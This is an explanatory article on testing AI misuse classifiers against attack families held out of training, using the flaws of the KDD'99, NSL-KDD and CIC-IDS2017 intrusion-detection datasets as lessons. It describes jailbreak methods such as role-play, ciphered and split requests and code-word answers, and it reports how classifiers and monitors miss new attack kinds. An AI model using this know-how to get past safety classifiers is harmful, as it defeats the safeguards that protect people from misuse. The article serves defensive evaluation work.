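# Testing AI misuse classifiers on attack families held out of training, with lessons from NSL-KDD

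## What misuse classifiers do and how they are scored

A misuse classifier is a model that flags prompts, answers or conversations in which someone is using an AI system for harm, such as writing malware or planning a biological attack. AI developers also train their language models to refuse such requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, argue that current training methods are not robust enough to prevent misuse on their own. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore run classifiers around their models. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from the AI governance institute GovAI, classes this kind of monitoring, along with access control, as a deployment-level safeguard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers as one of several layers of protection, alongside the model's own refusals and a later,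 offline search for abuse.

Attacks that nobody has collected yet are hard to detect. People who want forbidden help keep writing new jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model give help it would otherwise refuse. A classifier may score very well on attacks that closely resemble its training data and still miss new ones. Researchers who build intrusion detectors, programs that watch computer networks for attacks, met the same problem in two public datasets, KDD'99 and NSL-KDD. One way to test for it is to remove a whole attack family (a group of attacks that share a method, aim or origin) from the training data and measure detection on that family alone.

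### What goes in, what comes out, and what follows a flag

The simplest misuse classifiers read only the user's prompt, as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) does. Its successor, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), reads the model's answers, because prompts that look acceptable can still lead to harmful answers. This can happen when a conversation escalates slowly, when a role-play drifts, or in jailbreaks where the harmful content appears only once the model starts to answer. A classifier that reads only the answer can also miss attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could have a model answer in code words, which look innocent without the prompt that set them up, so their classifier reads each answer together with its prompt.

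Models that work as agents produce much longer records, full of tool calls and their results. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) used test conversations with a median length of about 19,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The researchers split each conversation into chunks, one for each distinct request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk separately. The choice of unit changes what a score means. Their classifier caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, but one harmful conversation can contain many chunks, so this figure doesn't measure the share of attackers stopped.

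A misuse classifier usually outputs a number, with higher meaning more likely harmful. For answers, *SalamahBench* (2026) distinguishes between judging the finished response, often with a category of harm attached, and classifying it as the model generates each token. Classifying during generation is useful because a verdict on a finished answer may arrive after the user has read it. Alfano and colleagues score every token and keep separate thresholds for the user's requests and for the model's help.

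The system around the classifier determines what happens next. *HaloGuard 1.0* leaves this to the application, which may block the prompt, send it to a larger model, ask the user to clarify, log it or pass it to a human reviewer. In Anthropic's Claude models, a flag can stop a request before any output or partway through an answer. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the software that sent the request then receives a refusal, usually with the policy area that triggered it (such as "cyber" or "bio"), and can often retry on another Claude model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an automatic switch to a less capable model for biology requests to Claude Fable 5, so a user whose request is wrongly flagged gets a weaker answer rather than none.

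### Three kinds of classifier

A fine-tuned text classifier is a language model, usually a small one, trained further on labelled examples to produce a harm score. It uses only the text, so developers can easily place it in front of any model, including one whose internals they can't access.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The model computes them anyway, so a probe adds very little work. Alfano and colleagues built one with about 350,000 trainable parameters. When it ran on a dedicated extra graphics processor, it cut the monitored model's output by 0.6% at 64 simultaneous users. But using a probe requires access to the activations, which outside customers of a closed model don't have.

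The remaining option is to prompt a general-purpose language model to act as judge. This requires no training, and the policy can be changed by rewording the prompt. But a judge comparable in size to the monitored model could double the cost of running the service, as Kramár and colleagues point out, and the results depend heavily on the prompt's wording. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested one model with four judging prompts on indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material a model reads are meant to redirect what it does. The share of attacks caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and the most sensitive prompt also flagged 18.9% of harmless records.

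None of these is best in every case. When Alfano and colleagues set each method to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, their probe scored 93.1% and a judge built on the model Kimi K3 scored 72.7%. But on short, isolated requests, the judges did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates. Many systems combine them. Kramár and colleagues let a probe decide the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to a judge. The pair made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars were wide.

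The kind of classifier also affects how much an evaluator can learn from a held-out test. Fine-tuned classifiers and probes are trained on labelled examples, so the evaluator can leave a family out of the training data. A judge has no such training set, so the evaluator can remove examples from its instructions but not whatever the underlying model learned in its own training.

In AI papers, "misuse" refers to what the user is doing with the system and implies nothing about the method of detection. In the intrusion-detection literature, "misuse detection" means comparing network traffic or system logs with stored signatures of known attacks, as opposed to anomaly detection, which flags departures from normal activity. Signature matching recognises only attacks that someone has already described, so misuse detection in this sense is no use against zero-day attacks, meaning attacks of a kind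 absent from the detector's training data or rules. That conclusion does not transfer to AI misuse classifiers, which learn from examples and may or may not recognise a new kind of attack.

### Thresholds and error rates

The system flags a record when its score exceeds a threshold. The invented scores below show how the choice of threshold affects the system's decisions.

| Prompt | True label | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
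|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreak asking for malware | attack | 0.95 | flagged | flagged |
| Nurse asking about fatal drug doses | harmless | 0.85 | flagged | passed |
| Request for a phishing email | attack | 0.80 | flagged | passed |
| Malware request in encoded text | attack | 0.75 | flagged | passed |
| Malware request inside a poem | attack | 0.60 | flagged | passed |
| Malware request split into small questions | attack | 0.40 | passed | passed |
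| Student asking how viruses spread | harmless | 0.30 | passed | passed |
| Programmer asking about a crash | harmless | 0.20 | passed | passed |
| Request for a recipe | harmless | 0.10 | passed | passed |
| Request for a holiday plan | harmless | 0.05 | passed | passed |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks flagged. At a threshold of 0.5 it is four out of five, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless records flagged, here one out of five, or 20%. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier no longer flags the nurse, but it detects only one attack in five.

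Neither rate means much without the other. One product Fomin tested, a prompt-injection detector from the company Deepset, flagged 99.8% of direct harmful requests but also 82.4% of harmless records. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" that makes harmful ones less likely to get through.

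AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless record. The five attacks and five harmless prompts in the table form 25 pairs. The top attack outscores all five harmless prompts, and each of the other four attacks outscores all but the nurse's, so 21 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

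AUROC is convenient for comparing classifiers, but an operator has to run one at a single threshold. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.84 might catch 80% of attacks at that threshold, or 20%. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on twelve jailbreak families and found cases in which AUROC was high but the detector missed most of a family at a strict threshold. This happens because AUROC averages over every possible false-positive rate, including rates that no operator would tolerate. The researchers recommend reporting the detection rate for each family at a stated low false-positive rate, and use 5% and 1%.

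### Random splits and the assumption behind them

All these figures depend on which records the evaluator tests on. Evaluators usually split the labelled records at random, training on perhaps 80% of them and testing on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this so that every record is used for testing once. In the five-fold version, the evaluator divides the records into five parts, trains five times, each time leaving out a different part for testing, and combines the results.

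Both procedures assume that future records will come from the same source as past ones, in the same proportions. This is reasonable for many tasks. Handwriting on envelopes, for example, will look much the same next year.

The assumption is doubtful for collections of attacks even before an attacker does anything new. Suppose somebody writes one jailbreak template and inserts 500 harmful requests into it. A random 80/20 split puts about 400 of these variants in training and 100 in the test, and a classifier that has only learned to recognise the template will catch nearly all of the 100. Its score on those variants accurately measures how well it detects that template, but not how well it detects other attacks.

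Fomin measured the size of the effect with probes and 18 public datasets. On one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 under five-fold cross-validation. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset in turn entirely out of training. The share of attack-and-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, about a twentyfold increase.

Attackers make matters worse by adapting to the classifier. They rewrite a refused prompt until a version works, so future attacks come disproportionately from whatever the classifier misses. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5 past its safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic judged this to be routine defensive work but still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and raises more false alarms on ordinary coding. The 99% figure covers only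 a technique the trainers already knew, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

Some developers already test on attacks from sources they kept out of training. Kramár and colleagues used existing jailbreaks, attacks buried in very long prompts and the output of automated attack tools only in the final test, not in training or validation. In the static jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts came from an attacker model that had produced none of the training data. These tests measure the language model's own refusals, not the performance of a classifier.

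### The held-out family test

The held-out family test, also called leave-one-attack-family-out, makes this systematic. The evaluator needs a set of attack families and two sets of harmless records with no record in common, one for training and one, C, for setting the threshold. Let a be the false-positive rate that the operator will accept. For each family f:

1. Train a classifier on the harmless training records and on every attack family except f. Write s_f(x) for the score it gives to record x.
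2. Score the harmless records in C and set the threshold t_f at the (1 − a) quantile of those scores, so that a share a of them lies above it.
3. Report the detection rate on f, which is the number of records x in f with s_f(x) > t_f, divided by the number of records in f.

The formulas in steps 2 and 3 come from Tehabsim and colleagues, who apply them to existing detectors without removing any families from training. Step 1 follows Fomin's definition of the held-out dataset test, or leave-one-dataset-out, which holds out a whole source dataset instead of a family.

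Step 2 uses only harmless records because an operator facing a new kind of attack has no examples of it for tuning the threshold. An evaluator who tuned the threshold on f would be measuring an easier task. The evaluator also needs to set a new threshold for each family, because each round produces a different classifier with its own scale of scores. Fomin found that the best threshold varied widely from one round to the next.

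This example uses three invented families of 200 attacks each: role-play jailbreaks, requests written in cipher, and requests split into innocent-looking pieces. The operator accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, and C contains 1,000 harmless prompts, so each threshold is the 990th-lowest score, and ten harmless prompts score above it.

| Family held out | Attack families in training | Threshold | Attacks flagged | Detection rate |
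|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | cipher, split requests | 0.62 | 182 of 200 | 91% |
| Cipher | role-play, split requests | 0.58 | 68 of 200 | 34% |
| Split requests | role-play, cipher | 0.71 | 156 of 200 | 78% |

Suppose a random split of the same 600 attacks gives a detection rate of 97%. The held-out results average 68%, but no single family has a rate close to that average, and the row for ciphers deserves the most attention. A classifier that has seen only attacks in plain English has learned little that would help it detect attacks in scrambled text.

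*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports more even results from a test of this design on four families of attacks that try to extract a model's hidden instructions. Each family in turn was held out of both training and validation, and the detector still caught 99.98% of attacks on average, with no false positives. But all four families have the same goal, so the result may reflect their similarity as much as the detector's ability to handle new kinds of attack.

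The three classifiers in the invented example are used only for testing. The deployed classifier will be trained on all three families, and the held-out results are an estimate of how the same training method might perform against a fourth.

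## What was wrong with KDD'99 and NSL-KDD

KDD'99 and NSL-KDD both come from network traffic that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated in 1998 for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Researchers condensed the traffic into KDD'99 for a machine-learning competition in 1999. Ten years later, in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues found that most of the records in KDD'99 were copies, and released a smaller and harder version called NSL-KDD. They wanted to know why detectors with published detection rates of 98% were so little used in commercial products. Much of the reason was the data and how people split it for training and testing.

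### From a simulated air base to KDD'99

Lincoln Laboratory wanted traffic that many research groups could share. Recording a real network would have exposed private information, and attacking one could have damaged it. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* that removing the private details from recorded traffic also proved impractical. So the laboratory built a closed network that imitated the traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet. Software simulated hundreds of programmers, secretaries and managers sending mail, browsing the web and logging in to remote machines. The team launched more than 300 attacks over seven weeks of training data and two weeks of test data. Six research groups received the training weeks with the attacks labelled, then ran their detectors on the unlabelled test weeks.

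The original evaluation already tested systems on unseen attacks, because the team reserved some attacks for the test weeks. In one of these, software on a compromised machine made one ordinary-looking web visit a day to a server controlled by the attacker, who sent commands in the server's replies. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems caught between 63% and 93% of the older attacks, depending on the category, but missed roughly half of the new attacks in the two categories where detection fell most.

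To make KDD'99, researchers ran the recorded traffic through a network-analysis program, Bro, which produced one record per connection between two machines. Each record has 41 features and a label, either "normal" or the name of one attack type. Tavallaee and colleagues sort the features into three groups. Basic features describe the connection itself, including its protocol and the number of bytes sent. Traffic features summarize recent connections, such as how many went to the same machine in the past two seconds. Some traffic features cover the last 100 connections instead, to catch slow scans that may send only one probe a minute. Content features come from the data inside the packets, such as the number of failed logins.

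The attack types fall into four categories:

- Denial of service (DoS): the attacker makes a machine too busy to serve its legitimate users, or crashes it.
- Probe: the attacker scans a network for information about its machines and weaknesses.
- Remote to local (R2L): someone without an account on a machine gains access to it over the network.
- User to root (U2R): someone with an ordinary account gains full control of the machine.

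These categories group attacks by what the attacker wants. McHugh objected in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) that they are of little use for describing the data a detector receives. Some DoS attacks send malformed packets and others fill up a mail server, and these look nothing alike on the network. The attacks in a category may therefore have little in common except their aim, which matters for anyone who wants to hold out a whole category.

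Al Tobi and Duncan report in *KDD 1999 generation faults* that the conversion also removed each connection's start time and the addresses and ports at both ends. The conversion treated every packet of ICMP, the protocol behind the "ping" command, as a separate connection, so an attacker who floods a machine with identical pings produces a huge number of identical records.

### Exact copies

Tavallaee and colleagues counted how many records remained in each file after they kept one copy of each.

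| File | Records | Original | Distinct | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | attacks | 3,925,650 | 262,178 | 93% |
| Training | normal | 972,781 | 812,814 | 16% |
| Training | all | 4,898,431 | 1,074,992 | 78% |
| Test | attacks | 250,436 | 29,378 | 88% |
| Test | normal | 60,591 | 47,911 | 21% |
| Test | all | 311,027 | 77,289 | 75% |

Attacks make up 80% of the original training records but only 24% once duplicates are removed. Two flooding attacks, smurf and neptune, account for over 71% of the original test file, so a detector's overall score on that file mostly measures how well it detects those two attacks. When one research group split the training data into ten consecutive parts for cross-validation, four of the parts contained only smurf records.

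Duplicate records in the training data bias a learning algorithm towards frequent attacks and away from rare ones, such as U2R, that tend to do more harm. Duplicates in the test data distort comparisons between methods. Tavallaee and colleagues tested a support vector machine that scored only 65% on the original test file, far below the other methods, because it misclassified one record that occurred very often. On the cleaned test file, where that record occurs once, the support vector machine's accuracy rose while every other method's fell.

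Splitting such data at random also causes leakage, meaning that information about the test records reaches the classifier before the test. The classifier can memorise the label of a training record and then be tested on a copy of it. If a record has ten copies and one lands in the test set of a random 80/20 split, the chance that none of the other nine is in training is 0.2 to the ninth power, or about one in two million.

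Al Tobi and Duncan think it was unreasonable to delete identical records, because without times and addresses nobody can tell a true duplicate from two separate connections that look the same. This objection seems weak for measuring detection, since the classifier has only the 41 features to go on and a second identical record tests nothing new, wherever it came from. The objection matters more for false alarms. If a harmless connection occurs a thousand times a day and the detector flags it, the operator gets a thousand alarms, and a file with one copy of each record can't reproduce that.

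Researchers still find duplicate records in new datasets. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) reports that 54.8% of 46.8 million attack and normal records from connected household and industrial devices were exact duplicates of other records. It also reports 905 sets of feature values that were labeled both harmless and attack. KDD'99 has the same labeling conflict on a larger scale. Al Tobi and Duncan cite earlier work that found 8,054 normal connections identical to records of one R2L attack, snmpgetattack. A detector that relies on these features cannot tell the two apart, however well it is trained.

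### How Tavallaee and colleagues built NSL-KDD

Even without the copies, the dataset was still very easy to classify. Tavallaee and colleagues took three random samples of 50,000 records each from the KDD'99 training file and trained seven common kinds of model on each sample, including decision trees, a random forest and a neural network. They then ran all 21 models on every record. For 98% of the original training records and about 87% of the original test records, all 21 models were correct.

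They then grouped the distinct records by how many of the 21 models had labelled them correctly. If a group made up a share p of the distinct records, they kept a share 1 − p of it, so larger groups lost a larger share of their records. The paper calls this "inversely proportional", but its numbers follow the 1 − p rule. The table shows the result for the test file.

| Models that were right | Distinct test records | Share of all distinct records | Kept in KDDTest+ | Share of the group kept |
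|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 589 | 0.8% | 585 | 99.3% |
| 6–10 | 847 | 1.1% | 838 | 98.9% |
| 11–15 | 3,540 | 4.6% | 3,378 | 95.4% |
| 16–20 | 7,845 | 10.2% | 7,049 | 89.9% |
| all 21 | 64,468 | 83.4% | 10,694 | 16.6% |
| Total | 77,289 | 100% | 22,544 | 29.2% |

KDDTest+ is the official test file of NSL-KDD. KDDTest-21 is a harder version with 11,850 records, which leaves out every record that all 21 models classified correctly. The training file, KDDTrain+, went through the same sampling as KDDTest+ and has 125,973 records.

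Suppose a classifier is right on every record that all 21 models got right, and on half of the rest. Its accuracy depends heavily on the file:

- On the distinct KDD'99 test records it gets 64,468 + 6,410.5 right out of 77,289, or about 92%.
- On KDDTest+ it gets 10,694 + 5,925 right out of 22,544, or about 74%.
- On KDDTest-21 it gets 5,925 right out of 11,850, or 50%.

The classifier is equally good in all three cases. None of the three figures is an estimate of accuracy on real traffic, because NSL-KDD's makers chose its mix of easy and hard records.

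This complicates a common explanation for lower accuracy on NSL-KDD. In *A Robust Comparison of the KDDCup99 and NSL-KDD*, Sapre, Ahmadi and Islam (2019) trained several classifiers on each dataset and tested them on the matching official test file. When the classifiers had to name each record's category, their average accuracy was 91.5% on KDD'99 and 71.3% on NSL-KDD. Sapre and colleagues attributed the 20-point drop to the redundant records in KDD'99. But the imaginary classifier above loses 18 points from the sampling alone. Redundancy probably contributed to the real drop too, but this comparison can't show how much.

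The sampling also raises the share of records that almost every model gets wrong, some of which are mislabelled or impossible to separate. The hardest group grows from 0.8% of the distinct test records to 2.6% of KDDTest+ and 4.9% of KDDTest-21. In addition, KDDTest-21 consists entirely of records that at least one of the 21 models misclassified. If a researcher compares a new method with, say, a random forest on that file, the random forest's own mistakes helped determine which records were included.

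### Near-duplicates from the same attack

Exact matching removes a record only if all 41 of its features match another record's, and many records in simulated attack traffic nearly match. FKIE-CAD's *KDD Cup 1999*, an entry in a German research group's catalogue of security datasets, reproduces four consecutive records from the neptune attack, which floods a server with connections and never completes them. The four records agree on 33 features. The other eight features are running counts or ratios calculated from them. Four of those eight are shown here.

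| Record | To this machine, past 2 seconds | To this machine, last 100 connections | Of those, to the same service | Share to the same service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |

These are near-duplicates, records that differ only in details irrelevant to their label. Removing exact copies leaves all four in place. If a random split puts records 1, 2 and 4 in training and record 3 in the test, the classifier scores a point just for recognising a flood it was trained on. The jailbreak template with 500 requests pasted into it creates the same problem in text.

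No published near-duplicate rate for NSL-KDD appears to exist, so the size of the effect is unknown. Researchers can measure it on better-documented data. For each category of attack, *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) puts 80% of the recording sessions in training and the other 20% in the test, so that no session contributes to both. It then trains the same kind of model on an ordinary random split of about 3.6 million individual records, and treats the difference in scores as the inflation due to shared sessions. This is hard to do for NSL-KDD because KDD'99 lacks the times and addresses that would show which records belong to one attack. Al Tobi and Duncan linked some remote-login records back to the DARPA recordings, but only with considerable effort. Without such links, an evaluator has to look for near-duplicates by comparing the records themselves, which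 a later section covers.

### Splitting the training file instead of using the test file

The third fault was in how researchers used the data. Tavallaee and colleagues found that many papers on KDD'99 drew their training and test records at random from the training file and ignored the official test file. This practice continued with NSL-KDD. For example, *Building an Efficient Intrusion Detection System Based on Feature Selection* (2019) describes cross-validation within KDDTrain+ as its main procedure and tests on KDDTest+ and KDDTest-21 as an extension.

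One legitimate reason to do this is that a single fixed test file gives only one score per method, which doesn't show how much the score would vary. *BARS* (2026), a paper on reducing false alarms, moves its NSL-KDD results to an appendix for this reason. With one pair of scores to compare, its statistical test can't return a p-value below 0.5, however large the difference between the methods.

KDDTest+ contains attack types that are absent from KDDTrain+, following the design of the DARPA evaluation. A test set split at random from KDDTrain+ contains none of these types, so it loses what made the official test informative.

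Counts of the new attack types differ. Tavallaee and colleagues give 24 types in training and a further 14 in the test data only. The total matches the 38 attacks that Lippmann and colleagues report in their summary of the DARPA evaluation, although the table in that paper covers 32. The labels in the released files show 22 attack types in the training file and 37 in the test file, of which 17 are new. Two training types, spy and warezclient, never appear in the test file. The figures of 24 and 14 come from a general description of the data, so the counts from the files are the ones to use when designing a test. Even then, accuracy on all of KDDTest+ mixes the 17 new types with 20 familiar ones and normal traffic, so measuring performance on new attacks requires scoring them separately.

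The results of the 21 models show directly how much the choice of test file matters. Tavallaee and colleagues ran the models on the whole KDD'99 training file and the whole official test file. Among distinct records, all 21 models were right on 93.8% of the training file and 83.4% of the test file. At least one model therefore failed on 6.2% of the training records and 16.6% of the test records, nearly three times the share. Any single model's accuracy would be higher than these figures on both files, because they count only the records that all 21 models got right. The models had also been trained on a small part of the training file, which slightly inflates the 93.8%.

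Part of the gap comes from a sharp change in the mix of categories between the two files, rather than from new attack types. *Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2018) tabulates this mix, in which R2L attacks rise from 0.8% of KDDTrain+ to 12.2% of KDDTest+. A detector that misses every R2L attack loses less than one percentage point of accuracy on a random split of the training file, but about twelve on the official test file. The neural network that Sapre and colleagues trained on NSL-KDD came close to this, correctly identifying only 0.73% of the R2L attacks in the official test file. So if a detector's accuracy fell from 99% on a random split to 80% on KDDTest+, some of the 19-point drop would come from categories it had never handled well, which were too rare in the random split for the problem to be noticed.

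### Traces of the simulation

Even a perfect split can't help if the attacks carry artifacts of the simulation, and McHugh complained that nobody had checked for this. The Lincoln team published no evidence that a detector would raise false alarms at the same rate on their artificial traffic as on real traffic. The data rates also looked too low to McHugh. Most days of training data seemed to average a few tens of kilobits per second for a base with supposedly hundreds of workstations, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. Of the attacks in the test weeks, 45 struck the same machine and almost all the others struck a few more, so a research group could have cut its false alarms by ignoring the rest of the base, though McHugh did not accuse anybody of doing this.

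Mahoney and Chan (2003) showed in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* that the problem was real. They used the following year's data, which came from the same programme and a similar simulated base. They tested a detector that they said "could not possibly work". It checked one byte of each packet that opens a connection and raised an alarm if that byte had a value that had not appeared in training. The best version checked the third byte of the sender's address and caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms, which would have been competitive with the top systems in the official evaluation. When they mixed in real traffic from a university server and repeated the test, the same detector caught no attacks.

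The reason was that the simulated traffic was too regular. Only 29 remote addresses opened connections to the base in the attack-free weeks, against 24,924 in the real traffic, so an unfamiliar address was a strong sign of an attack in the simulation but common in real traffic. The time-to-live value, a counter that limits how long a packet can travel before routers discard it, also revealed attacks. Several unrelated attacks had values of 126 or 253, which never appeared in the training traffic. Mahoney and Chan believe this happened because the team generated attack and background traffic on different physical machines.

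Later accounts often exaggerate the time-to-live problem, which was a smaller leak than the addresses. A 2007 item in the newsletter KDnuggets says that all the malicious packets carried one of the two values. Mahoney and Chan list seven attack types with those values, and their detector caught 24 of the 177 attacks when it used the time-to-live byte.

More serious detectors benefited too. Mahoney and Chan examined the detections of their own system, LERAD, which learns rules about normal connections, and checked whether the feature that triggered each detection was related to the attack. On the simulated traffic, LERAD detected 87 attacks, 49 of them through a related feature. With real traffic mixed in, it detected only 30, 25 of them through a related feature. Most of the lost detections had been spurious, but about half of the detections based on related features were lost as well.

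Researchers disagree about how far this affects KDD'99. Tavallaee and colleagues argue that it does not, because none of the 41 features records an address, a time-to-live value or the other fields in question. Al Tobi and Duncan hold that KDD'99 inherits every fault of the dataset it was derived from. Tavallaee and colleagues are right about those fields, but simulated users who behave too regularly would also produce regular byte counts and connection rates, which KDD'99 does record. Nobody seems to have measured how much this regularity helps a detector. Tavallaee and colleagues accept that some of the problems McHugh identified remain in NSL-KDD, but defend the dataset because researchers had little else to use.

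NSL-KDD's official page at the University of New Brunswick now lists the dataset as unavailable, and FKIE-CAD advises using it "with reservations, if at all". Researchers still report results on unofficial copies.

### The same problems in CIC-IDS2017

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, at the university that produced NSL-KDD, released CIC-IDS2017 in 2017 to replace the ageing datasets. It contains about 2.8 million records in 15 classes, made from traffic between real machines in a controlled network. *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets* (Catillo, Pecchia and Villano, 2023) reports that the paper that introduced the dataset had more than 2,300 citations by April 2023. For about four years, most users accepted the data without checking it.

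Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), went back to the raw recordings and found faults at nearly every stage. The first was in the program that groups packets into flows, the equivalent of KDD'99's connections. A TCP connection, the usual kind on the internet, ends when both sides have sent a closing packet, but the program ended the flow at the first one. The leftover packets became a second flow with the same label as the original, even though it contained only the end of the connection. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset.

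Many of the labels were also wrong. The dataset's makers had marked a flow as an attack if it passed between an attacking machine and its victim during a set period, without checking what it contained. Many such flows carried no data from the attacker. Engelen and colleagues relabelled these as attempts, and the number of password-guessing attacks on web pages fell from 1,507 to 151. Records of botnet traffic, in which infected machines contact their controller, fell from 1,956 to 738. Another class, with 230,124 records, came from a denial-of-service tool called Hulk that didn't work, because it sent requests to close the server connections it was supposed to keep open.

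A random forest trained on the original data had learned the data's faults. It recognised botnet traffic partly by a packet that signals a failed connection, because the controller had refused connections from most of the infected machines. It distinguished the leftover fragments of different attacks by header lengths and similar details, which reflected the tools used and were unrelated to the harm. The time-to-live problem was similar but had a different cause.

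Lanvin and colleagues (2022), in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset*, found further faults in the recording itself: packets in the wrong order, duplicated packets, and attacks that were not labelled as attacks. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* reports many more faults in both CIC-IDS2017 and its 2018 successor. Exact copying was therefore a milder problem in these newer datasets, but traces of the simulation were as serious a problem as before.

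The headline scores showed none of this. Engelen and colleagues trained the random forest on 75% of the data and tested it on the rest, before and after their corrections, and its overall accuracy was 0.99 both times. The change showed only in individual classes. For botnet traffic, the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.60 to 0.99. Catillo and colleagues use an invented example to show how an overall figure can hide such differences. Out of 10,000 attacks, 9,900 are of type A, 50 of type B and 50 of type C. A detector that catches every A but no B or C has a detection rate of 99%, and so does one that catches 9,800 of the As and every B and C.

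Catillo and colleagues also point out that some features identify the attacks, especially the source address when one machine launches them all. Even without such features, simulated attacks and simulated normal traffic can be so regular that a classifier using a single rule does fairly well on many of these datasets. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, Flood (2025) compared intrusion benchmarks with datasets from other fields and found the benchmarks less complex than even simple datasets from those fields. Flood also reviewed more than 40 conference papers, examined four of them in detail, and reports that flaws in the data could degrade accuracy by over 90%.

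Correcting the data was worthwhile, but the random forest's near-perfect scores on the corrected version still come from types of attack it was trained on. Flood argues that a simple split into training and test data can't show whether a detector generalises, and Catillo and colleagues suggest testing detectors on intrusions left out of training. Researchers have since run such tests, including on corrected versions of CIC-IDS2017.

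## How intrusion detection tests claims about zero-day attacks

Researchers often claim that their intrusion detectors can catch zero-day attacks. Sommer and Paxson gave a reason to doubt this in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Machine learning had succeeded commercially at recommending products and reading printed text, but operators of real networks rarely used it to look for attacks. They argued that this was because machine learning is good at "finding activity that is similar to something previously seen". A program that reads text has thousands of examples of every letter, but a detector of new attacks has, by definition, no examples of those attacks.

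A detector trained only on harmless traffic needs no examples of attacks, but it must treat anything unlike its training data as an attack. This works only if that data covers all the harmless traffic the network will ever carry, which Sommer and Paxson call the "closed world" assumption. They therefore expected machine learning to be better at finding variations of known attacks than new kinds of attack.

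### Six ways to imitate a new attack

Nobody can collect tomorrow's attacks, so researchers use stand-ins. The six designs below differ in what is new to the detector.

| Design | What is new in the test | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen types in an official test file | some attack types, and often the mix of traffic | the network and the features |
| One attack class held out | the held-out class | the network, the harmless traffic and the other attacks |
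| Training on harmless traffic only | every attack | the network and the harmless traffic |
| Synthetic variants of known attacks | small changes to known attacks | the attack families and almost everything else |
| Later traffic | the date, and any attacks that began after the cut | the network |
| Another network's dataset | the network and its harmless traffic | the features, and often the types of attack |

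NSL-KDD's official test file follows the first design. In *Jev-IDS*, Severo, Quincozes and Dias (2026) used it to test Jev, a commercial model that answers preset questions with probabilities instead of text. Given one labelled example of each traffic category, Jev caught 83.8% of the attacks of new types but only 79.0% of all attacks, so it did worse on the familiar types. A single example of a category as broad as denial of service reveals little about the many attack types within it, so Jev had little information about even the familiar types. The sample had only 300 connections, and Jev, a general-purpose model, may have encountered NSL-KDD in its own training.

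*Zero Day Attacks* (2026) raises a more basic objection to research of this kind. In ordinary security usage, a zero-day attack exploits a flaw that the defenders don't know about, and it need not produce unusual traffic. In the six designs, however, "new" means only that the detector had no such attack in its training data. *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that supports the point about traffic. Snort, which matches traffic against stored signatures, caught 17% of 183 attacks on flaws that its rules did not cover. Signature matching can therefore catch some new attacks, because attackers can exploit a new flaw with familiar-looking traffic.

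### Detectors trained only on harmless traffic

*Machine Learning Techniques for Intrusion Detection* (2013) describes an early comparison that made this approach attractive. Detectors trained on labelled attacks did better on known attacks than detectors trained without labels, but they lost much of their accuracy on unseen ones. The detectors trained without labels did about equally well on both.

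In *Utilising Deep Learning Techniques for Effective Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2020), Hindy, Atkinson and colleagues trained an autoencoder on three-quarters of the harmless traffic in CIC-IDS2017. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record and then tries to reconstruct it. Theirs compressed 18 features of a connection into nine numbers. The reconstruction error is larger for records unlike the training data, so it can serve as an attack score. Hindy and colleagues then measured the detection rate for each attack class, none of which the autoencoder had seen in training.

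They reported zero-day detection of 75–98% on this dataset. The results depend heavily on the error above which the detector flags a connection.

| Traffic | Flagged at 0.15 | Flagged at 0.10 | Flagged at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 4.8% | 9.5% | 18.9% |
| DoS (Hulk) | 98.2% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| Distributed DoS | 92.2% | 97.9% | 99.7% |
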